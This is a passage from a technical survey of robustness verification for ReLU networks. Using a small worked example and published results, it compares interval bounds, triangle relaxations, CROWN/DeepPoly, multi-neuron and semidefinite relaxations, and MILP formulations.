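Part of this error would remain without the ReLUs. Raising x2 raises z1 and lowers z2 by the same amount, so x2 has no effect on z1 + z2, which equals 2·x1 and lies in [−2, 2]. Interval propagation gives [−4, 4] because it drops the signs before adding. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) analyse this loss in networks without ReLUs in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. With two layers, the exact radius of the output is |W2 · W1| · epsilon, since multiplying the matrices first lets opposite terms cancel. Interval propagation gives |W2| · |W1| · epsilon. They call the ratio of the exact radius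 to the interval radius the tightness of the bound, which is 1/2 for z1 + z2.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron's input z can lie anywhere in [l, u], with l negative and u positive. Over this range the graph of ReLU is a bent line that runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then diagonally up to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing it is the triangle with those three corners. If y is the neuron's output, the triangle consists of the points where

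y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The last inequality describes the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The triangle's error is largest at z = 0, where the real output is 0 but the triangle allows anything up to −u·l/(u − l). A neuron whose range extends far on both sides of zero therefore adds a large error, while a stable neuron adds none.

*Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) replaces every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation. Finding the smallest margin then becomes a linear program.

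In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper edge is y ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two edges gives

y1 + y2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The triangle relaxation keeps the relation z1 + z2 = 2·x1 that intervals lose, which tightens the bound from 4 to 3. But the margin's lower bound is still 2.5 − 3 = −0.5, so the verifier fails again. All three bounds on the sum grow in proportion to the perturbation radius, so one can also compare the radii each method certifies.

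| Method | Bound on the sum at radius 1 | Lower bound on the margin | Certifies every radius below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Triangle | 3 | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Exact | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Both relaxations fail because they allow both neurons to reach their worst cases at the same time. The first neuron outputs 2 only at the input (1, 1), and the second outputs 2 only at (1, −1), but intervals allow both outputs together.

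The triangle has a subtler version of the same problem. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive 1 and output 1, yet the triangle allows each to output 1.5, for a sum of 3. The point z = 1, y = 1.5 lies in the triangle because it is an average of the corners (2, 2) and (−2, 0), with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. The first neuron reaches those corners at the inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the second reaches them at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the relaxation averages over a different pair of inputs for each neuron. If both neurons had to use the same inputs and weights, their sum could not exceed 2, because it does not exceed 2 at any input.

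### Linear bounds from the output back to the pixels

Solving a linear program for every neuron in a large network takes too long for routine use. Two similar methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, avoid this by bounding each neuron with just two straight lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, and *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly.

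The upper line for an unstable neuron is the upper edge of the triangle. The lower line is y ≥ a·z for some slope a between 0 and 1. Both methods choose a = 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it and a = 0 if it extends further below, which leaves the smaller area between the lines. Keeping both lower edges of the triangle would be tighter, but Singh and colleagues point out that an expression containing p neurons with positive coefficients would then have 2^p possible lower bounds.

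To bound the margin from below, the verifier works backwards:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result never exceeds the real margin.
3. Each line depends on the neuron's input, which is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute that sum and collect the terms.
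4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only pixels remain.
5. The smallest value over the perturbation set is the value at the clean image minus epsilon times the sum of the absolute weights.

The last step applies the formula for a linear classifier. The lines require a range [l, u] for every neuron, so the verifier first runs the same procedure on each neuron, starting with the earliest layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total computation is on the order of m²n³. Zhang and colleagues computed bounds for networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

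In the small network, both outputs have negative weights in the margin, so step 2 uses the two upper lines:

2.5 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5

The linear program gives the same answer. Singh and colleagues begin their own worked example with the same two neurons, and they too obtain 3 by substituting back to the inputs and 4 by adding the ranges. Their example ends with two output scores, the first at least 1 and the second at most 2. Bounding the scores separately shows only that the first minus the second is at least −1. Bounding the difference as a single expression shows that it is at least 1, because a neuron that contributes equally to both scores cancels out.

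The choice of lower line also matters. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, made the lower line parallel to the upper one. Zhang and colleagues compared it with CROWN on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, certifying each image against one randomly chosen rival class. CROWN raised the average certified l-infinity radius by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, which is still less than half of 1/255.

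A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, explain why it remains loose. They distinguish geometric loss, which comes from enclosing the neurons' possible inputs in a box of separate ranges, from functional loss, which comes from using poor linear bounds over that box. They show that α-CROWN has no functional loss, so all of its looseness comes from the box, which treats the neurons as independent.

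The linear bound for the small network is loose because it must hold over the whole box from −2 to 2, while real inputs reach only half of it. The pairs (z1, z2) they produce fill a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Over the diamond, the constant 2 is a valid upper bound on the sum of the ReLUs. Over the box, a linear bound must be at least 4 at the corner (2, 2) and at least 2 at the corner (2, −2). Because the bound is linear, it must then be at least 3 at their midpoint, (2, 0). Real inputs reach that point, so no choice of slopes can bring the bound below 3.

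### How looseness compounds through layers

In a deeper network, an error in one layer widens the ranges computed for the next. For example, suppose the small network has another neuron, whose input is y1 + y2 − 2.5. That input actually lies between −2.5 and −0.5, so the neuron is off for every image in the perturbation set and has no effect on the scores. A verifier that uses triangles bounds the input by 0.5, so it treats the neuron as unstable, with an output of up to 0.5. With intervals, the limit is 1.5. If the neuron adds to a rival's score with a weight of 10, the verifier must subtract 5 points from the margin with triangles, or 15 with intervals, for a loss that no image in the set can cause.

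Some stable neurons thus become unstable in the verifier's calculation, and neurons that really are unstable get wider ranges and larger triangles. Wong and Kolter say the ranges matter so much because, if they are too loose, the relaxation admits patterns of activity in the later layers that do not correspond to any input.

Depth loosens interval bounds the most because they lose cancellations at every layer. Mao and colleagues proved that in networks without ReLUs, the tightness of interval bounds at random initial weights falls exponentially with the number of layers. Back-substitution is exact on such networks because it keeps the signs of the weights when it multiplies them. It introduces errors only at unstable ReLUs, but errors from earlier layers still carry over into each layer's ranges.

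### The convex relaxation barrier

Better algorithms can tighten these bounds only up to a limit. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) defined a family of verifiers for feedforward networks with convex perturbation sets. Each verifier finds a range for every neuron's input, then replaces each layer of activation functions with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound that are valid over those ranges. Interval bounds, Wong and Kolter's method, CROWN and DeepPoly all belong to the family, and the last two give numerically identical bounds.

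The optimal member of the family uses the largest convex function that stays below the activation function and the smallest concave function that stays above it. For ReLU, these are the edges of the triangle. No other member can prove a higher lower bound on the worst-case margin. On the small network with c = 2.5, no member can prove a bound above −0.5.

Some verifiers instead solve the dual problem, which removes the network's equations as constraints and adds each equation's violation, weighted by a multiplier, to the objective. Any set of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, and the verifier searches for multipliers that raise this bound. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces a valid set.

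Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the exact problem, which penalises violations of y = ReLU(z) itself, gives the same best bound as the triangle relaxation. Once the multipliers on these violations are fixed, the problem separates into one small problem per neuron, which is to minimise a weighted sum of z and ReLU(z) over [l, u]. The bounds match because a weighted sum has the same minimum on the graph of ReLU as on the triangle around it.

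The primal and dual versions of a relaxation give the same bound if its bounding functions have limited slopes. The result about the exact dual requires that no two outputs of an activation layer depend on the same input. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh layers satisfy this, as does max pooling when its windows do not overlap. The limit holds for given neuron ranges, so a verifier that gets narrower ranges from an exact solver could exceed it.

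Exact solvers, branch-and-bound and methods that limit how fast the network's output can change fall outside the family. So do semidefinite relaxations, which can represent interactions between neurons in the same layer, and the method in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), which relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. Verifiers outside the family are not always tighter. Salman and colleagues note that semidefinite relaxation can be looser than theirs when a layer has only one neuron. According to *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024), every fixed convex relaxation has large errors on at least one ReLU network.

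### How much of the gap is looseness

The barrier would matter little in practice if it lay close to the truth and existing verifiers were still far below it. To test this, Salman and colleagues computed the optimal bound itself. This takes two linear programs for almost every neuron, one for each end of its range, and the whole calculation must be repeated for each image. Their experiments ran on 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

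They compared the optimal linear program with PGD and with Wong and Kolter's faster method, which they call greedy. They also ran the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues for up to an hour per problem. The MNIST networks below have two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The adversarially trained network, ADV-MLP-B, is trained separately for each radius at which it is tested, while the normally trained network is the same at every radius. The figures are error rates, so PGD gives the lower bound.

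| Training and radius | PGD | MILP | Optimal linear program | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18% to 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11% to 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Normal, 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
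| Normal, 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37% to 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, attacked accuracy is 84.14% and the optimal linear program's certified accuracy is 38.41%, a gap of 45.73 points. MILP proved that the true robust accuracy is between 65.63% and 83.75%. At least 27.22 points of the gap are therefore verifier looseness, and at least 0.39 points are vulnerability that the attack missed. The other 18.12 points could be either, because MILP ran out of time.

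True robust accuracy thus lies between 65.63% and 83.75%. The midpoint between attacked and certified accuracy, 61.28%, is at least four points too low.

Solving the linear program to optimality lowered the greedy method's error bound by 9.75 points. The greedy bound was at least 36.97 points too high, so this removed at most about a quarter of its looseness. A better solver could not remove the rest, which comes from the relaxation.

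The same subtraction divides the gap between PGD and the optimal linear program for each row of the table, in percentage points:

| Training and radius | Gap | Looseness, at least | Missed vulnerability, at least | Unresolved by MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 5.87 | 4.26 | 0.01 | 1.60 |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 17.23 | 11.91 | 0.05 | 5.27 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 45.73 | 27.22 | 0.39 | 18.12 |
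| Normal, 0.02 | 16.35 | 12.93 | 0.10 | 3.32 |
| Normal, 0.03 | 45.33 | 17.03 | 0.06 | 28.24 |
| Normal, 0.05 | 44.58 | 3.91 | 0.00 | 40.67 |

In the first four rows, proven looseness makes up between 60% and 79% of the gap. The low figure in the last row does not show that the linear program was nearly exact there, because MILP could not settle about 41% of the images within an hour. The small numbers for missed vulnerability are also only minimums, since the unsettled images may include many vulnerable ones that PGD failed to break.

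### Certified radii and attack radii

Salman and colleagues also measured looseness as a distance. For each image, they searched for the largest radius that a verifier could certify and the smallest radius at which PGD succeeded. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, PGD's radii were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii, even with the optimal linear program. They report a factor of 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10, but the median gap for one adversarially trained network was 24.67% of PGD's radius, a factor of about 1.3.

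A modest ratio between the PGD and certified radii can produce a large gap between attacked and certified accuracy. One small convolutional MNIST network, adversarially trained at radius 0.1, had an average certified radius of 0.086 and an average PGD radius of 0.155. An image with those two values is undecided at radius 0.1, because PGD finds no adversarial example and the verifier can't certify the image.

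Part of the ratio may also come from PGD overestimating the true radius. But Croce and Hein measured an average error of only 2.7% on a small network for the l2 norm, and an error of that size would explain very little of a factor of 1.5.

For adversarially trained MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer, the median gap between the optimal linear program and PGD grew from 33% of PGD's radius with two hidden layers to 64% with nine. This is consistent with errors compounding through layers. But doubling the number of convolutional layers in another adversarially trained network left the gap at about 36%, so depth alone does not determine it. All of these radius figures come from ten images per dataset, because the linear programs took so much computation.

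### Training a network to suit a loose verifier

Salman and colleagues note that the barrier need not prevent high certified accuracy, because training can find a network on which a loose relaxation happens to be accurate. The optimal linear program did come much closer to the exact error on their networks with certified training. They give the example of Gowal and colleagues, who trained networks with interval bounds, the loosest in the family. This reduced the lowest certified error from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues computed the final certificates with MILP to avoid favouring networks trained for a particular verifier.

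In a two-layer network without ReLUs, each input affects each output along one path through each hidden neuron, and a path's contribution is the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues showed that interval bounds for such a network are exact only if, for each input and output, no two contributions have opposite signs. The small network breaks this rule, since x2 contributes +1 to the sum through one neuron and −1 through the other.

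Under this rule, if a two-layer network of this kind has ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, only 19 of the 100 signs in its overall weight matrix can vary freely. Mao and colleagues proved that interval training raises tightness in networks without ReLUs. They found the same effect in experiments on ReLU networks, where interval bounds became almost exact. They connect the restriction on signs to the lower clean accuracy of such networks.

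For some functions, no amount of training would make the analysis exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that even the most precise single-neuron relaxation cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes certain functions of several variables. Those functions are fairly simple, being convex, monotone and piecewise linear.

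Salman and colleagues still expected that "in all cases, tighter estimates should lead to better results". However, Mao and colleagues report that interval training consistently outperforms training with tighter bounds, and they cite earlier work's explanation that tighter bounds create harder optimisation problems. The expectation does hold for checking a finished network, because the weights no longer change and a tighter bound can certify more inputs but never fewer.

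Adversarial training does not optimize for tight verifier bounds. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, training methods that did not use intervals barely increased tightness. The experiments also showed that a network does not generally need high tightness to be robust, so an adversarially trained network can be robust at many inputs where a single-neuron relaxation cannot certify it.

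## Tighter relaxations that treat neurons or inputs jointly

A verifier can get past the single-neuron barrier by keeping some of the dependence that the triangle relaxation discards. Researchers have tried constraining several neurons together, relaxing each neuron over all of its inputs, and tracking products of neurons' values. All three can certify the small network with c = 2.5, which the triangle relaxation cannot.

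### Constraints over groups of neurons

In the small network, the pair (z1, z2) never leaves a diamond inside the box of separate ranges. Let y1 and y2 be the two outputs. A joint relaxation takes all the points (z1, z2, y1, y2) that the diamond produces and encloses them in the smallest possible convex set, their convex hull. This hull has five corners:

| z1 | z2 | y1 | y2 | y1 + y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
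| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear function on the hull is largest at a corner, so y1 + y2 never exceeds 2. The lower bound on the margin is therefore 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is exact.

All of the improvement comes from the constraint that z1 and z2 lie in the diamond. With just their separate ranges, the bound would still be 3, so grouping neurons helps only if the verifier also has constraints that link their inputs.

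Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, introduced relaxations that treat k ReLUs of a layer jointly. Their verifier is known as kPoly. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, made the approach fast enough to use many more groups. PRIMA handles each layer as follows:

1. Run a fast verifier such as DeepPoly to get linear constraints on the neurons' inputs.
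2. Choose overlapping groups of k neurons.
3. For each group, bound every combination of its inputs with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 constraints.
4. Split the resulting region wherever an input crosses zero, so that every ReLU is linear on each piece.
5. Compute a convex set that contains all the pieces with their outputs, and add its constraints to the linear program.

For the small network, step 3 includes bounds on z1 + z2 and z1 − z2, which describe the diamond exactly. Müller and colleagues use the same diamond with one corner cut off as an example, and one constraint they obtain is y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2. In the small network, the right-hand side equals 1 + x1, whereas the triangle relaxation gives 2 + x1.

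A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, too many to use all of them. PRIMA divides the layer into sets, usually of 50 or 100 neurons in its ReLU experiments, and picks groups within each set so that any two share at most a fixed number of neurons. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* notes that kPoly used much smaller sets and that the larger ones made PRIMA significantly more precise. It adds that researchers choose these settings by trial and error, and that some groups are redundant because other groups' constraints already imply theirs.

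Exact hulls take much longer to compute as groups grow, because the hull of k neurons has 2k dimensions, one for each input and output. The best exact algorithms can take time on the order of n^k for n corners, and n also grows quickly with k. Müller and colleagues report that a standard algorithm needs several minutes for one group of four ReLUs, while their approximate method needs less than 50 milliseconds. Their method adds the outputs one at a time to keep the dimension low, and any error enlarges the set, so the certificates remain valid. For groups of three, it was 200 times faster on average than the exact computation and produced sets only a few percent larger in volume. Both sets had about a third of the volume that separate triangles allow. They also found that many groups of three worked better than fewer, larger groups.

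### One neuron over all of its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gets past the barrier while still relaxing neurons one at a time. It builds on an exact mixed-integer formulation by Anderson and colleagues. Its tighter relaxation describes a neuron's output in terms of all the separate inputs that make up the total input z, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only z.

On the square from −1 to 1, ReLU(x1 + x2) equals 2 at the corner (1, 1) and 0 at the other three corners. Because the function is convex, its tightest concave upper bound over the square depends only on these corner values. The same reasoning applies to the other neuron:

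ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + min(x1, x2)

ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 + min(x1, −x2)

The sum is therefore at most (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2, which is again exact. The upper edge of the first neuron's triangle is 1 + (x1 + x2)/2, the average of 1 + x1 and 1 + x2. At the input (1, 0), the new bound limits the neuron's output to its true value of 1, while the triangle allows 1.5. So the barrier applies to relaxations that use only a neuron's total input, but not to every method that treats neurons one at a time.

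The general theorem covers a ReLU neuron whose inputs each lie in a known range. It gives the exact convex hull of the neuron's inputs and output, using the triangle's two lower bounds and a set of upper bounds. With d inputs of non-zero weight, there are at least d upper bounds and at most ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ inputs from d. For d = 2, these are the two bounds inside each minimum above. For d = 100, the upper limit on their number is about 5 × 10^30.

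A verifier doesn't need to list them all. Given a candidate solution, it can find the most violated bound in time proportional to d. A slightly slower version of the search is easy to describe:

1. Set every input to the end of its range that makes z largest.
2. Sort the inputs by how close the candidate solution puts each one to the opposite end, as a fraction of its range.
3. Starting with the closest, move the inputs to that opposite end one by one until z becomes negative.
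4. The inputs moved before that point, and the one that made z negative, determine the bound.

The paper used this search in two verifiers. OptC2V solves the triangle linear program, then for three rounds adds the most violated bound for each neuron and solves again. FastC2V works backwards through the network as DeepPoly does, but when the current solution violates one of a neuron's new bounds, it replaces the neuron's upper line with that bound.

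De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, wrote two solvers that run on graphics processors and work on the dual of this relaxation. One keeps only a small active set of the constraints, and the other uses memory proportional to the size of the network. They obtained better bounds than off-the-shelf solvers in about a tenth of the time. They also found that the original formulation can be looser than the triangle if it omits the range of z. That range is often calculated more carefully than the ranges of the separate inputs, so a verifier should use both.

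The new relaxation treats a neuron's inputs as independent, which is correct for pixels but not for the outputs of a hidden layer. Suppose the small network first computes x1 + x2 + 2 and x1 − x2 + 2, passes them through ReLUs that are always active, and subtracts 2 from each in the next layer. The network still computes the same function, but each unstable neuron now has only one input, so the relaxation reduces to the triangle and the bound returns to 3, unless the verifier merges the two linear layers first. A joint constraint on the two neurons still gives 2, because back-substitution recovers the diamond.

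### How many more images these methods certify

Both papers tested several of the same networks at the same radii. The figures below are counts out of the first 1,000 images in each test set. The fully connected MNIST networks were trained normally, the small CIFAR-10 network was trained adversarially, and the convolutional MNIST network was trained with certified training.

| Network and radius | DeepPoly | Triangle linear program | FastC2V | OptC2V | kPoly | PRIMA | Not broken by attack |
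|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, 0.026 | 160 | 201 | 279 | 429 | 441 | 510 | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100, 0.026 | 182 | 223 | 269 | 384 | 369 | 428 | 820 |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 200, 0.015 | 292 | 344 | 477 | 601 | 574 | 690 | 901 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200, 0.015 | 259 | 307 | 392 | 528 | 506 | 624 | 911 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, 2/255 | 359 | 373 | 390 | 398 | 399 | 446 | 482 |
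| MNIST, large convolutional, 0.3 | 652 | 743 | 691 | 771 | 736 | 775 | 804 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle linear program on every network but the last, and it was faster. On the first network it took 9 seconds per image, compared with 51 for the linear program, so a method that gets past the barrier can take less time than one that only reaches it. OptC2V was much slower and needed almost an hour per image on the network with eight layers of 200 neurons.

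On the adversarially trained network, the triangle linear program leaves 109 images undecided. PRIMA proves that at least 73 of these are robust, so at least two thirds of the gap came from the verifier's looseness. The remaining 36 images could be robust or vulnerable. Joint constraints may not account for all 73, because PRIMA also encodes some neurons exactly with MILP.

The gain was smaller on a larger adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 neurons, also at 2/255. PRIMA certified 483 images, 24 more than kPoly, but the attack failed on 613, so 130 remained undecided. On the first MNIST network in the table, PRIMA left 332 images undecided even though it certified 309 more than the triangle linear program.

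The last row also shows that an attack can miss vulnerable images. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reported that 831 images survived its attack on this network, but Müller and colleagues give an upper bound of 804, so the earlier attack missed at least 27 vulnerable images. Those images were among the 60 that OptC2V left undecided, between the 771 it certified and the 831 that survived the attack. At least four of the 60 were robust, since PRIMA certified 775. Vulnerable images that the attack missed therefore account for much of the gap on this network, unlike on the adversarially trained one.

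### Semidefinite relaxations

For input z, a ReLU's output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The equation holds because y equals either 0 or z. It also makes the verification problem hard because it multiplies unknowns.

A semidefinite relaxation introduces a new variable for each product of two unknowns and arranges these variables in a matrix. The square of any weighted sum of the unknowns is a weighted sum of such products and can't be negative. The relaxation requires this to hold when the new variables stand in for the products, which makes the matrix positive semidefinite, but it doesn't require the variables to equal the products. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons in a layer, so the relaxation can keep pairwise dependencies without choosing groups of neurons.

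In the small network, adding the equations for the two neurons and rearranging gives

(y1 + y2 − x1)² + (y1 − y2 − x2)² = x1² + x2²

The right-hand side is at most 2, so y1 + y2 ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This argument uses only the ReLU equations, the input limits and the fact that squares are never negative, and a basic semidefinite relaxation keeps all three. The lower bound on the margin is about 0.09, so the relaxation certifies the input, though its bound is looser than the joint hull's. It cannot prove a bound below 1 + √2 without further constraints, because it allows x2 to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, as if x2 were 1 half the time and −1 the other half.

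Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang published a relaxation of this kind for adversarial examples in 2018, and Dathathri and colleagues published a version that needs less memory in 2020. Computing time remains the main obstacle because it grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. *SDP-CROWN* puts the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with the best solvers and hardware. Müller and colleagues left the 2020 verifier out of their comparison because it takes many hours per image.

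*SDP-CROWN* is a hybrid method for the l2 norm that needs less computation. Ordinary bound propagation encloses an l2 ball in a box before relaxing the neurons, and in n dimensions the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bounds and tightens their constant terms with a semidefinite argument, which adds one parameter per layer instead of n².

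For example, let x1 and x2 be the inputs of two ReLUs and let them range over a disc of radius 1. Bound propagation gives

ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

and SDP-CROWN reduces the constant from 1 to 1/√2. The largest value of the bound on the disc falls from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the exact maximum. For a single layer of n ReLUs with the ball centred at zero, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n.

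The paper measured certified accuracy on 200 images per network. "Full semidefinite" is an earlier verifier that solves the whole relaxation.

| Network and l2 radius | Attacked | Full semidefinite | SDP-CROWN | Triangle linear program | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 54% | 53% | 32.5% | 9% | 1.5% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 84.5% | too slow | 81.5% | 10% | 0% |
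| CIFAR-10, CNN-C, 24/255 | 47% | too slow | 42.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 72.5% | too slow | 63.5% | too slow | 2.5% |

In the first row, the full semidefinite verifier left two of the 200 images undecided. The triangle linear program's gap was 45 points, at least 44 of which came from the looseness of its relaxation. The full verifier took about 18 minutes per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN.

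These results don't carry over directly to adversarially trained networks and l-infinity perturbations, because the researchers retrained every network to limit how quickly its output can change with its input, and because bound propagation is unusually weak for the l2 norm. On the large CIFAR-10 network, multiplying limits on how much each layer can stretch a perturbation certified 47.5% of images in about a second, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN.

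### What relaxations cannot represent exactly

Baader and colleagues call the analysis of a network precise if it gives exact lower and upper bounds on every box of inputs. They prove that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x1, x2) has a precise analysis under the triangle relaxation.

The proof starts from the fact that a finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Around some point on the line x1 = x2, every neuron therefore either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Baader and colleagues show that, near this point, a network with a single ReLU gives triangle bounds at least as tight as the original's. To compute the maximum, this simpler network must be

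x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

When x1 and x2 are both between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation bounds this expression above by (x1 + x2 + 1)/2. At (1, 1) the bound is 1.5, while the maximum of the two inputs is 1.

The relaxation over all of a neuron's inputs avoids this problem because it gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, so the upper bound on the output is 1, which is exact. This is consistent with the theorem because Baader and colleagues count relaxations over several inputs as multi-neuron, although *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* calls its own method single-neuron.

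Functions of one variable are easier. Baader and colleagues proved that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be represented by a network that the triangle relaxation analyzes precisely. If a relaxation treats all the ReLUs of a hidden layer jointly, this extends to every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable, and one hidden layer is enough.

Joint relaxations have limits too. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* considers the strongest possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which computes the exact convex hull of each layer's behaviour, however many neurons the layer has. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that for every convex polytope of inputs with more than one point, and every T > 0, there is a ReLU network for which this relaxation's lower bound is at least T below the true minimum.

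The paper's example has two inputs between −1 and 1. Its first layer produces outputs u1 and u2, and the rest of the network computes

|u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

The first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The expression's true minimum is 1. A convex relaxation has to include the midpoint, where the expression is 0, and constraints on later layers cannot remove it. If the margin were this expression minus 0.5, the input would be robust with a worst-case margin of 0.5, but no layer-by-layer convex relaxation could certify it.

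Constraints that span several layers still face the limit unless they span every layer. The paper shows that, for any fixed fraction below 1, a relaxation can take the exact hull of that fraction of the network's consecutive layers and still have an arbitrarily large error on some network. The proof inserts enough identity layers that no window of that size covers both of the parts that matter. A relaxation that spans the whole network gives exact bounds, but computing it is as hard as the original problem.

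The paper also proves that for any network and any convex polytope of inputs, another network computes the same function on that polytope and the strongest layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds for it. The proof constructs this network by adding layers that clip the original output to its true minimum and maximum, so building it requires already knowing the exact bounds.

The paper presents this as something single-neuron relaxations cannot do, but the comparison is uneven. Baader and colleagues required one network to give exact bounds on every box, while the positive result fixes the input region first. With a fixed region, clipping makes even interval bounds exact. In the small network, the sum s of the two ReLUs never exceeds 2, so replacing it with 2 − ReLU(2 − s) doesn't change its value. The interval bounds are 0 to 4 for s, −2 to 2 for 2 − s, and 0 to 2 for the new expression, which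 is its true range. The maximum function is better evidence of a real difference, because relaxing its one neuron over both inputs gives exact bounds on every box.

### Do the theorems explain the measured gap?

These theorems concern exact bounds, but certifying an input requires only a positive lower bound on its margin. With c = 3.5, the small network's worst-case margin is 1.5, and the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is 1 too low but still certifies the input. An inexact bound changes certified accuracy only when its error is larger than the worst-case margin.

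Although interval bounds cannot be exact for the maximum, they can be arbitrarily close. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any error above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function so well that its interval bounds are within that error of the exact ones on every box. The theorem does not show that training would find such a network, or that it would be of practical size.

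The results on multi-neuron relaxations establish large errors only on networks built to produce them, and don't show how often training produces similar networks. The measurements above suggest that training matters a great deal. The triangle linear program left 641 of 1,000 images undecided on the first normally trained MNIST network, but only 61 on the one with certified training, even though the radius was much larger for the second network. The same theorems apply to both networks, so they cannot explain the difference.

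The number of additional images that a tighter method certifies is better evidence about the gap on trained networks than the theorems are. The theorems matter more for choosing a method. Because no fixed convex relaxation is exact on every network, a verifier that must settle every input has to split the problem into cases. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* proves that, under its rules for when to stop splitting, the strongest layerwise relaxation never needs more cases in the worst case than a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But each case takes longer to solve, and the paper leaves a practical algorithm to future work.

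## Exact verification and what it found between the two bounds

An exact verifier determines whether an input is robust by treating the on and off states of unstable neurons as separate cases. It still uses relaxations, but only to rule out many cases at once. If it finishes for every test input, it gives the network's true robust accuracy. The gap between attacked and certified accuracy can then be divided into robust inputs that the incomplete verifier failed to certify and vulnerable inputs that the attack failed to break.

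### A ReLU as a 0/1 variable

Tjeng and colleagues write verification as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables can only be whole numbers. Take an unstable neuron with output y and an input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The program gives it an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u · a

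y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

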